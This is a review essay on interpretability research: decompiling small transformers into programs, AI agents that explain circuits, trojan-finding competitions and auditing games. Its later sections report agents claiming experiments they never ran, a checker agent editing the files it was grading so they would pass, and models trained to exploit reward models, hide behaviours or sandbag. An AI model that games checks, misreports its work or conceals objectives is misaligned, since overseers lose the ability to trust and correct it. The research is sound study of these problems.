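s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
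a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2 = project(op=bias)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The first two lines label each position with the symbol just before it. If the string is 1, 3, 4, 2 and the network has already copied the 1 and the 3, the labels are:

| Symbol | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 |
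|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in `a1` | | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 |

The current symbol is the 3 in the last column. Line 3 searches for a position labeled 3 and finds the one that holds the 4. Line 4 fetches the 4, and line 5 gives it a high score.

An omitted option starts the copy by making the separator match the position labeled with the start marker. That position holds the 1. After the final 2, the matching position holds the separator. Line 5 gives markers no score, so the small constant scores in line 6 determine the output, which is the marker that ends the string.

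This is the well-known mechanism that attention heads use to continue a repeated sequence, and it is one of the explanations on Casper's list of chosen tasks. The software recovered it without a person having to look for it.

The program works only if every symbol is unique, because otherwise line 3 would find several matches. If symbols can repeat but pairs of neighboring symbols can't, the network has to match the last two symbols. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled one such network at two stages of training. The earlier version scored each of the two matches separately and added the scores. The final version used its MLP to combine three neighboring symbols into one variable and matched on that. Both versions copied almost perfectly, so the mechanism had changed while the function stayed nearly the same.

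### How much a person still has to do

In many of the programs, people had to interpret some steps themselves. One network learned a language of brackets, nested at most four deep. Its program works out each symbol's share of the input, as the letter-counting program does, and passes the shares to an MLP function that no primitive matched. By inspecting sample inputs and outputs, the researchers found that the function allows another opening bracket if

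$$\text{share of opening brackets}-\text{share of closing brackets}<4\times\text{share of start markers}$$

The start marker occurs once, so its share can serve as the unit for measuring the other shares. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the opening brackets have a share of 1/2, the closing bracket has 1/4, and the start marker has 1/4. The difference between the opening and closing shares is 1/4, which equals the start marker's share, so the depth is 1.

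Across all the published programs, primitives replaced 34 percent of the `select` operations, 30 percent of the `project` operations and 19 percent of the MLP functions. Two programs fell below the 90 percent threshold after these replacements, one from 92 to 80 percent and the other from 94 to 86. The software automates pruning more completely than it automates interpretation.

The researchers also knew the tasks, which seems to have influenced their library. One primitive picks out every third position, which is useful for a task that interleaves three strings. Another compares the numbers of 0s and 1s, which two of the tasks require. In effect, the library supplies some of the hypotheses that Casper wanted solvers to form themselves. A blind challenge, in which readers see only the extracted programs, would be a better test.

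### Which networks became programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as generalizing if it got at least 90 percent of the longest inputs completely right. Besides the algorithmic tasks, they used formal languages, which are rules about which strings of symbols are allowed. For the formal languages, the network had to list the symbols that could come next.

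| Best network for each task | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, generalized | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, did not generalize | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, generalized | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, did not generalize | 3 | 0 |

On the algorithmic tasks, all three failures were on networks that did not generalize. If the eight successes had fallen at random among the 11 tasks, the chance of this would have been 1 in 165. For the languages, the corresponding chance is about 8 percent, so that evidence is much weaker. One of the three languages counted as not generalizing narrowly missed the cutoff, at 88.3 percent.

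Three of the nine decompiled languages are also less impressive successes, because they need no attention. One allows every string of 1s, so its program is a constant. The programs for the other two are tables of which symbols can follow which.

Comparing networks trained on the same task is more informative. For copying a string backwards, decompilation worked on a four-layer network that generalized. It failed on a two-layer network that got none of the longest inputs right, even though that network was perfect on short inputs and its program would have been much smaller before pruning. Task difficulty and network size therefore cannot explain the whole pattern.

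The link between generalizing and being decompilable is still not exact. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks with different random starting weights. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups were not identical. On the task of copying strings without repeated pairs, all ten networks generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved strings, none of the ten generalized but two could be decompiled.

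### Is the network or the method to blame?

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues argue that failing to extract a program from a network that does not generalize is a scientific insight about transformers, "not … a failure of a method". Such a network may rely on a collection of heuristics, so there may be no short program to find.

The test itself explains part of the pattern. To succeed, a program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including those where the network gives erratic answers. The researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 symbols but poor on the longest inputs, and tried again to decompile them using only the lengths from training. This worked for three of them. For the other three, replacing layer normalization with a constant still reduced the match accuracy to nearly zero.

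The five languages whose networks generalized but could not be decompiled are a bigger problem for the claim. The method worked on brackets nested at most 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not on brackets nested at most 3 deep, although that network was perfect at every length tested. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the inequality above gives a short, correct program for this task. The network may compute the same thing in a way that depends on layer normalization, which the method cannot describe. If so, the failure is stronger evidence about the limits of the programming language than about whether the network follows a simple procedure.

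Some of the failures probably do reflect the networks. When the researchers pruned the networks on which the method had failed, leaving layer normalization intact, most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90 percent. Theory also predicts that one of the five languages has no program in C-RASP, a closely related dialect.

A control experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. The InterpBench networks have natural-looking weights but follow known RASP programs, so if the extraction method failed on them, the networks would not be the cause. The networks that Sun and Toneva trained to check permutations would be an even better test. They follow six known methods for the same task, so the software should return programs that differ as those methods do. The software would first need a small extension, because its `aggregate` operation covers only the current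 and earlier positions, while Sun and Toneva's networks attend in both directions.

### Programs and interpolation again

Casper suspected that networks usually interpolate and that most contain no short program. These results rule out the strongest version of that view, since ordinary training produced short programs that nobody had built in. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the tasks came from research on which tasks have short RASP programs.

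In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) had pointed out that RASP includes programs that a transformer can represent but would struggle to learn. Some would need different weights for each input length. They defined a restricted version, RASP-L, and argued that transformers can learn its programs in a way that carries over to longer inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues took several of their tasks from this work, which made sense because they were testing whether networks contain the programs that the theory predicts. But because they chose tasks this way, 8 out of 11 is not an estimate for tasks in general.

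The training was also very different from Casper's. Each of these networks was trained on up to 1.9 million randomly generated strings, and most of the tasks have far too many possible strings for a network to store the answers. The same weights also process every position, which favors a procedure that works anywhere in the string. Casper's network was trained repeatedly on the same 6,400 or so pairs, always in the same two positions.

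The line between a program and a table is also less clear than the dispute implies. The extracted program for sorting whole numbers has five lines, but one of them uses a learned table of roughly 150 by 150 scores. The network finds the next number to output using these scores, which are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one. A person can see that pattern and replace the table with a sentence. In Casper's transformer, each row has its own pattern and the tables are jagged, so even a five-line program extracted from it could be very hard to understand.

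### What Casper's transformer would require

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to decompile Casper's transformer this way. The first step should be easy because the network has only one layer. Layer normalization does not appear to be an obstacle either, since the sum that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used to describe the residual stream contains no rescaling. Eight heads would produce a program of 104 lines before pruning, according to the size formula from Huang, Bakalova and colleagues.

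Pruning it could help to settle the dispute about attention. The network answers at a third symbol that never changes, so each head makes the same comparison every time. The score that a head gives to position *s* must have the form

$$b[\text{symbol at }s]+c[s]$$

where *b* is a list with one entry per symbol and *c* has one entry per position. Without *b*, the head copies from the three positions in fixed proportions, which is exactly what Heimersheim and Hobbhahn imposed when they froze the attention. The software would therefore test, head by head, whether *b* matters. Goldstein's results suggest that heads 2 and 4 would keep their lists, and plotting the entries would show whether they change steadily with the number.

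The 90 percent threshold would be too low for this test. The frozen network already passes it, so the software could delete every *b* and still report success. A program that barely passed could be wrong on nearly 1,300 pairs, about seven times as many as the network gets wrong. A sensible threshold would be at least 99 percent.

The library would also need new primitives for the MLP. It has none that compares a sum with a threshold or requires two conditions at once, so it could not express the two filters and the AND, or Goldstein's row painting. It does have a primitive that makes a separate entry for every combination of its inputs, which a program could use to come close to storing the label of every pair in one huge table. The researchers measure a program's length in lines, so such a program would count as short even though it would explain almost nothing. The software would also have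 to count the entries in the tables.

Generalization to longer inputs was the best predictor of success in their experiments, but it can't be tested here because every input has three symbols. The nearest substitute is accuracy on the pairs that Casper held out, but a network can do well on those just by interpolating.

Even if all this worked, the result would be a program that contains lists of learned numbers. To turn those lists into a labeling rule, a solver would need something like the formula search that Michaud and colleagues used on their tables. That search might find the smooth curves along which the labels switch, but probably not the remainder of $x^{1.5}$.

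## Giving the job to AI agents

The decompiling software can only suggest primitives that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues put in its library, whereas an AI agent can suggest anything it can put into words or code. The agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, reads the output from running it, and decides what to do next. Agents could therefore take over coming up with hypotheses, the step that Casper considered hardest.

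### Observe, guess, intervene, revise

HyVE (short for "hypothesize, validate, explain") is an agent that explains a network one component at a time, where a component is an attention head or an MLP layer. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They tell HyVE which components matter and give it five examples of inputs with their correct outputs. For each component, HyVE then goes through these steps:

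- It writes and runs code to observe the component's activity on various inputs, and summarizes what it sees.
- It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
- It plans an intervention, predicts the result, runs the experiment and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. Its instructions are to reject the hypothesis if the result is ambiguous.
- After a rejection, it proposes another hypothesis, up to a limit of three.

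One of HyVE's test networks follows the RASP program that computes what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE found that the MLP layer's output for an x was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were within 0.07 of one another. HyVE correctly guessed that the layer marks each x. To test the guess, it replaced the layer's output for an x with the output for another letter, which had about 97 percent of the effect it expected, and the reverse replacement had about 99 percent.

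Khan and colleagues also used HyVE to study how Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta, adds three numbers. HyVE first proposed that one attention head carried the third number to the position where the model gives its answer. Disabling the head did not reduce accuracy. That result alone would have suggested that the head did nothing, but HyVE rejected its first hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup for two others. Disabling all three heads did more damage than disabling just the other two, which supported the new hypothesis.

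### Results on 84 small networks

To measure how well agents do this, Khan and colleagues made a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench from 84 of the InterpBench networks, whose mechanisms follow known programs. They labeled each of the 163 components with one of five roles and a short description. HyVE has to choose the role, describe the component and say what task the whole network performs. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts. The results for four models, in percent, were:

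| Model running HyVE | Correct roles | Component descriptions | Correct tasks | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 58 | 75 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 59 | 83 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67 | 25 | 25 | 62 |

The scores for roles are less impressive than they look, because HyVE has access to each component's type, which narrows the choice. Three roles apply only to MLP layers and two only to attention heads. Of the 120 MLP layers, 72 are "mappers", which transform the value at each position. Of the 43 heads, 32 are "aggregators", which summarize several positions. Choosing "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head would give the correct role 64 percent of the time, and Qwen did barely better. The component descriptions are a better measure of understanding, and even the best models received less than 60 percent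 of the available credit for them.

On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from what they had observed, but their plans for testing those hypotheses were weaker. For example, one agent planned to test the attention head in the x-counting network by replacing its output with its average and checking whether the network's answers changed. This can show that the head matters, but not how it works. The test would therefore miss a mistake in another description of this head, which said that it pays more attention to x's than to other letters. The head actually attends equally to every position, and paying more attention to x's would make the fraction too high.

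GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were often incomplete. Many of the coding errors were mundane, such as arrays with the wrong dimensions or positions miscounted because of the start marker. These errors left some components without a supported hypothesis after three rounds, and HyVE then kept its last guess. Better helper functions might prevent many of these errors even if the models' reasoning didn't improve.

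### How much the examples give away

HyVE's task is much easier than Casper's. HyVE doesn't have to find the important components, and each network has only about two of them. The networks also follow RASP programs, unlike Casper's.

The examples may make the rule even easier to find. In one task, the network multiplies each number by the length of the list, so (2, 4, 6) becomes (6, 12, 18). Most people could work this out without the weights after seeing a list of another length. Khan and colleagues did not measure how often an agent could describe the task from the examples alone, so their results lack the black-box baseline that a hidden-rule challenge needs.

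Their other results suggest that this baseline would be high. When they removed the testing step and kept each model's initial hypothesis, the share of tasks described correctly fell from 63 to 60 percent for GPT-5.4, from 75 to 65 for Claude and from 83 to 69 for Gemini. HyVE's instructions are also to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. That is sensible for getting the task right, but it makes the task score a poor measure of what HyVE learned from the network.

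Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without making it follow HyVE's steps. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did. But it intervened on only 15 of the networks, and for four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. HyVE was better at describing the components, which are harder to guess from examples than the tasks are.

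The ranking of the models also changed on Llama-3-8B. Human judges rated Claude's descriptions correct for 8 of the 10 components and GPT-5.4's for 6. Gemini, which had the best task score on the small networks, got only 1 right. It often inferred that a component caused the answer because its activity was correlated with the answer. Ten components of Llama-3-8B are too few to rank the models reliably, but they show that good results on networks built from programs may not carry over to ordinary ones.

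### Comparing agents with published explanations

Another way to test an agent is to give it a network that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six published circuits and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. After a closer look, they concluded that this comparison was a poor test, even though the agent had seemed competitive with the human experts.

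Published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study described a head in the language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word or word fragment. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous fragment received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. An agent graded against the original study could therefore lose marks for describing this head more accurately.

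The comparison also leaves out how the agent reached its conclusion. Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked it to explain each component in one go. It scored about as well as the agent, which ran several rounds of experiments on each component and often tested its guesses on new kinds of sentence. The researchers think the agent's approach is better and that the score doesn't reflect this. But the extra experiments may not have improved the explanations, and agreement with published work can't show which is true.

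A more serious problem is that the model may have memorized the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, it listed many of the components and their roles from memory. During the experiments, it had not mentioned recognizing the task and had mostly not used the original paper's terms. GPT-5, which judged the answers, had also memorized the circuit. Khan and colleagues left this task out of their benchmark because agents might recall it.

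To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{real result}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

Claude's score hardly changed until the noise level α exceeded 0.7, then fell substantially. Claude was therefore not just reciting what it remembered, since noise would not have affected that. But its good scores at lower noise levels could mean either that it remembered the answer or that it could still detect the real pattern. Repeating the experiment on an unpublished circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

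### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the network's output. Some of a head's weights determine where it attends (KQ), and others determine what it copies from there (OV). The researchers exchange each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

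$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\Big)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the exchange changes the network's predicted probabilities for the next word. An agent that sorts heads into groups gets a high score if the heads in each group are close to one another and far from those in other groups. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

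On five circuits, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, which is better than chance but not very good. In four of the five circuits, groups with higher scores tended to agree more closely with the published ones.

The test can detect bad groupings but not wrong descriptions of what a group does. Two heads that barely affect the output will also look similar, even if they do different things, because exchanging them changes little.

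Swapping weights between attention heads could still be useful for Casper's transformer, where Goldstein found that heads 2 and 4 matter most. All the heads are in one layer, which adds up their outputs, so swapping two heads' KQ weights has the same effect as swapping their OV weights. One swap would be enough to test whether heads 2 and 4 are interchangeable.

### Checking the agents' work

Agents can produce explanations much faster than people can check them. In a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan argued that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run interpretability experiments to knowing whether to trust them. For example, some agents claimed to have done ablations that were not in their code.

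Tan and his collaborators built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to do the checking. It reads a research report together with its code and data, reruns the experiments and completes a checklist (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026, *The Story is Not the Science*). The team tested it on 20 projects by AI agents and 10 by people. It found at least one reproducibility problem in 93 percent of the projects, and at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that did not follow from the results, in 80 percent.

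The first figure overstates how bad the research was, because it includes coding errors that the agents soon fixed, but some problems were serious. In a study of the Mary-and-John circuit, an agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit had kept −4.2 percent of the network's performance, meaning that on average the circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents make such mistakes because they remember the published conclusion. Another agent claimed that a circuit was important, although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts.

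MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, plus 51 that they had missed. Some of the 51 reflect disagreements about the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. The human reviewers caught a case that MechEvalAgent missed, in which a research agent had presented a result from a single translation task as if it applied to the full set of tasks.

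In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the files it was supposed to assess so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions nearly stopped these edits, but the checker still occasionally altered code it was supposed to rerun unchanged. In a hidden-rule challenge, the setter can avoid part of this problem by scoring the solver's rule automatically on new inputs, but a person or agent would still have to examine the experiments to judge the mechanism.

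### Fresh rules for agents

Casper's challenges are no longer a fair test of an agent, because the answers are public. Casper published both rules, and *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* links to a notebook that reproduces Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's results for the image network. Jane Street has also explained its puzzle in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*. A language model may have seen these pages in training, and an agent with internet access could look them up.

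A setter can partly check what a model remembers by asking for the answer without supplying the network. *Reveree* (2026) reports such a check on public puzzles in which the solver must find a secret text inside software. Given only the descriptions, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact secret for 7.4 percent of the puzzles in one collection, and no model did so for any puzzle in another. But a model may remember enough of an answer to guide its guesses without being able to reproduce it exactly, so using new rules is safer.

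The closest existing test is *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, to follow randomly generated rules. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car, such as its age and color, and decides whether to buy it. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the facts. GPT-5.1 sees the model's answers for ten cars and writes down its guess at the rule, which another language model then applies to 90 new cars. The researchers repeat this with the output of an interpretability tool added, and compare the result with what GPT-5.1 achieves from the examples alone.

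For models not trained to explain their decisions, agents working from examples alone produced rules that were 75.0 percent accurate. The best tool, which estimates how much each fact contributed to an answer, raised accuracy to 79.7 percent. It helped more with identifying which facts the rule uses, raising that score from 62 to 78 out of 100.

The hardest rules are trees that use four facts. Such a tree has 16 possible endings, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them, so a solver has to get the rest of the rule from inside the model. The best tool raised accuracy on these rules only from 57 to 61 percent, while always giving the more common answer could score up to 60 percent.

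Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude Code to improve the solver. It tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, for roughly $600. The best version was 80.6 percent accurate on scenarios Claude Code had not used for development, compared with 79.2 percent for the best existing tool. Claude Code did not find a new way to get information out of the models.

Unlike Casper's solvers, who could run the number-pair network on every possible pair, the solver in Pando can't choose its own inputs or experiments. It also doesn't have to give a mechanism, and it is tested only on inputs that the model labels correctly, so the labeling rule and the learned function agree on every test input. The tools' advantage in Pando shrinks with more examples. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reuses the procedure on 80 rules, along with a Pando baseline that copies the answer from the most similar example.

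Newer models may also exceed these results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to search a larger Gemma model's 131,072 features, which are directions in its activity, for the one that best represented a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. The agents were almost as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the concept, but much worse at finding ones that make the model write about it, and they often misread their measurements. Their scores closely tracked the general ability of the models they were built on, which suggests that stronger models will do better.

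*Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) describes how a person using Claude Code, with web search turned off, solved another Jane Street puzzle by putting a network's scrambled layers back in order. This did not require finding the rule the network follows. The Bau Lab puzzles come closer because they use newly trained networks, but solvers are told the task. ARC's 432-parameter network would also be a good test of whether an agent can find a mechanism, because nobody has a full explanation that the agent could remember.

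As of early December, nobody seems to have published a test in which current agents must recover new, hidden rules from small networks trained in the ordinary way, with full access to the weights. Such a test would be affordable. HyVE cost $0.40 to $1.76 per network with the three commercial models, and each of Pando's 720 models is thousands of times larger than Casper's transformer. The test's organizer could have a program draw the rules at random, train a network on each, and keep the rules private until the test is over.

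Besides measuring a black-box baseline, the setter could give some agents the right examples but the weights of a different network. If those agents described the rule as well as the agents with the right weights did, then the agents did not get the rule from the weights.

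## What success on small networks says about larger models

Even if an agent passed such a test on small networks, its methods might not work on a language model with billions of weights. Casper's argument about size applied only to methods that failed. He thought his networks would probably be much easier to understand than a highly intelligent system in high-stakes use, so a method that failed on them might not be very promising for safety. He did not treat success on a small network as evidence that a method would work on large ones, even after Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had solved both challenges. In his retrospective, he still expected "very limited amounts of progress and little scalability" from attempts to thoroughly understand non-toy models on tasks that nobody had cherry-picked.

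### Are large networks harder to read?

Success on small networks is weak evidence that the same methods would work on larger models, because the solvers relied on their networks being small. They could run the transformer on every possible input and look at a picture for each of the image network's 200 neurons. Small size also made trial and error practical. According to StefanHex, the pair examined attention patterns, swapped activity between inputs, switched off neurons and tried other things before they noticed the structure in the embeddings of the transformer, which had only one layer.

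*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, gives three reasons to expect models with over 70 billion weights to be harder to analyze. Layers can build on one another in far more ways, so nobody can inspect the heads one by one. Superposition may be more severe, although this is a hypothesis. Each output may also depend a little on many heads, which would make it hard to attribute the output to any one of them.

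Casper's inference has a gap too, because some things are harder in a small network. His transformer had more than 200,000 weights and only about 6,400 training labels, or over 30 weights per label, so it could easily store the labels as a table. Steerling, an 8-billion-weight language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 170 tokens per weight. It cannot store all that text, so it has to rely more on regularities. The jagged lists in Casper's transformer could therefore be partly a product of its tiny dataset, though the regularities a larger model finds may not be tidy rules.

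Some tools also work only on language models, such as an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions in words about another model's activations. It would be useless on a network trained only on pairs of numbers, but that failure would not be evidence against using it on language models. Casper's inference is much more convincing for methods that should work on any network, such as causal scrubbing.

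When he set the challenges, Casper asked whether larger systems, or systems designed to be interpretable, might be substantially easier to understand. The evidence so far is mixed. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could make sense of nine image models and found no benefit from more weights or data. The newest models seemed less interpretable than older ones.

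*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit in six language models and found that difficulty did not rise steadily with size. The design of the attention heads mattered more. In models whose heads share some of their weights, a common way to save computation, one or two heads were mostly responsible for the behavior, and disabling them cleanly broke it. In models of similar size with fully separate heads, the circuits were spread out and changed with the input. Six models are too few to rule out other differences between the two groups as the cause.

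*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* covers models with a built-in module for human-readable concepts. All four of its measures of interpretability improved with scale over a thousandfold range of computing power. Trends from small models predicted the loss of a larger model, Steerling, fairly closely, but for the interpretability measures they gave only bounds within the natural range, which is a much weaker check.

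Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network will be harder or easier to solve. Testing methods directly on large models, with answers the solvers did not choose, is more informative.

### Planted triggers in an image classifier

Casper lists three ways to test an interpretability tool: use it to predict how a model will handle unusual inputs, to control the model by changing its weights, or to replace the model with a simpler program. His first two challenges tested replacement. In September 2023, he and his colleagues opened a competition to test prediction, using a convolutional network that sorts ordinary photographs into a thousand categories.

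The organizers had planted 16 trojans of three types in the network (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Some responded to a small picture pasted into the photograph. For example, a pasted clownfish made the network answer "albatross". Others responded to a visual style, such as wood grain. The rest responded to an everyday object, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada".

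Twelve of the triggers were public. For each one, entrants had to produce ten images or captions that would help other people recognize it. The organizers showed these to 100 workers, who chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and the previous record was 49 percent, set in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced the benchmark. Yun's team set a new record. But entrants could look up these triggers while developing their methods, so this part was not a blind challenge for them.

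The other four triggers were secret. Entrants knew which wrong answer each one produced and, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, had one guess per trigger, by any means they liked:

| Wrong answer | Trigger | Yun's team | Nicolson | Moore's team | Tagade and Rumbelow | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
| Drum | Carrot | Carrot | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Barrel |
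| Coho salmon | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | White dog |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | Christmas tree | Boxing gloves |

The organizers accepted all of Yun's and Nicolson's guesses. Some of the wrong guesses look like things a healthy network might associate with the category, such as boxing gloves with a punching bag. Both winning entries dealt with this problem by comparing the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson turned words into directions in the network's activity, measured how strongly each category's score responded to each word, and looked for words that mattered more in the trojaned network than in the clean one. Someone looking for a fault that arose in ordinary training would rarely have a clean copy.

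This was a success on a network that was not a toy, but the competition lacked a proper black-box baseline. The secret triggers fooled the network on between 18 and 40 percent of images, so a person could run the network on a large photo collection, pick out every image it wrongly labeled a lawn mower, and look for an object that keeps appearing. The organizers do not report how well this would have worked, so the results show that interpretability tools can find such triggers, but not that the tools are necessary for finding them.

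The style triggers remained hard to identify, although they made the network misclassify 82 to 100 percent of images. Casper and colleagues thought that current tools might be bad at showing styles, or that people might be unable to recognize them.

### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditing game applies the same idea to language models. One team trains a model with a hidden fault, and other teams try to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found this hidden objective.

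Auditors could also find clues in the training data, so a win alone does not show that looking inside the model helped. Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning, which is evidence that looking inside the model helped. The success rates may be too high, however, because the researchers had developed the agents on the same game.

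*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreated Anthropic's model using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The new model learned 52 supposed biases of reward models from invented documents and exploited them by, for example, recommending movies or writing whole numbers with a decimal point. Two black-box techniques had revealed something about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples from Anthropic's model. They almost never worked on the new model once it had learned to resist questioning.

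The researchers then tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The hope is that each feature has one meaning. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that responded wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a movie or encouraging someone to vote. But they knew the objective in advance, and the feature also responded to chemistry and technology. They were unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditor.

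*Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a game the UK government's AI Security Institute ran about detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests. It reports that black-box methods largely failed, while methods that read the models' internals were more promising but easily confused.

### When asking works better than looking

Other tests with planted secrets had the opposite result. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one kind of model to give hints about a secret word, another to obey encoded instructions, and a third to assume its user was a man or a woman. All three denied any knowledge of their secrets. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without extra evidence.

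Reading the models' internals usually improved on this simple baseline. To check that the evidence came from the secret itself, the researchers also extracted the same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This gave no benefit, except that the original model could already decode some of the instructions. But black-box techniques that got the model to continue a suitable text did best, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the instructions and the user's gender. A model may be able to refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations, in which case reading them would not reveal it.

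Interpretability looked more effective in an earlier draft of the study. The researchers had trained two of the model types almost entirely on their secrets, which left obvious traces throughout the models' activity. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, reading the internals became less effective. A planted fault can therefore be unrealistically easy to find in a model's internals, just as a compiled network is unrealistically easy to decompile.

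*AuditBench*, the largest comparison of this kind, uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half were trained on example conversations and half on documents describing the behavior, and all were then trained not to disclose it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

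With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52 and 58 percent by having a second model write many varied prompts. Tools that used the model's internals helped only on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had weaker concealment training. They raised the average for that group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6 percent. On models with stronger concealment training, the tools that used internals made the agent slightly worse.

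Some clear successes don't show in the averages. One model was selectively skeptical of laws that regulate AI, and the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs when it could only talk to the model. It noticed in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two black-box tools did slightly better, at 15.

The agent did not always guess correctly, even when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. Casper had said much the same about small networks, so this difficulty, at least, seems to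 carry over to larger models. The researchers tested only one agent, though, and better ones may have less difficulty.

### Tasks chosen because nobody had studied them

An auditor can find a planted behavior without finding the mechanism behind it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, a benchmark of four tasks for methods that look for mechanisms. Two of the tasks were already in common use: arithmetic and the sentences about Mary and John. The team chose the other two, multiple-choice questions about an object's color and school science questions, because researchers had hardly studied them. This makes it harder for a method to succeed only because it has been refined on the same examples.

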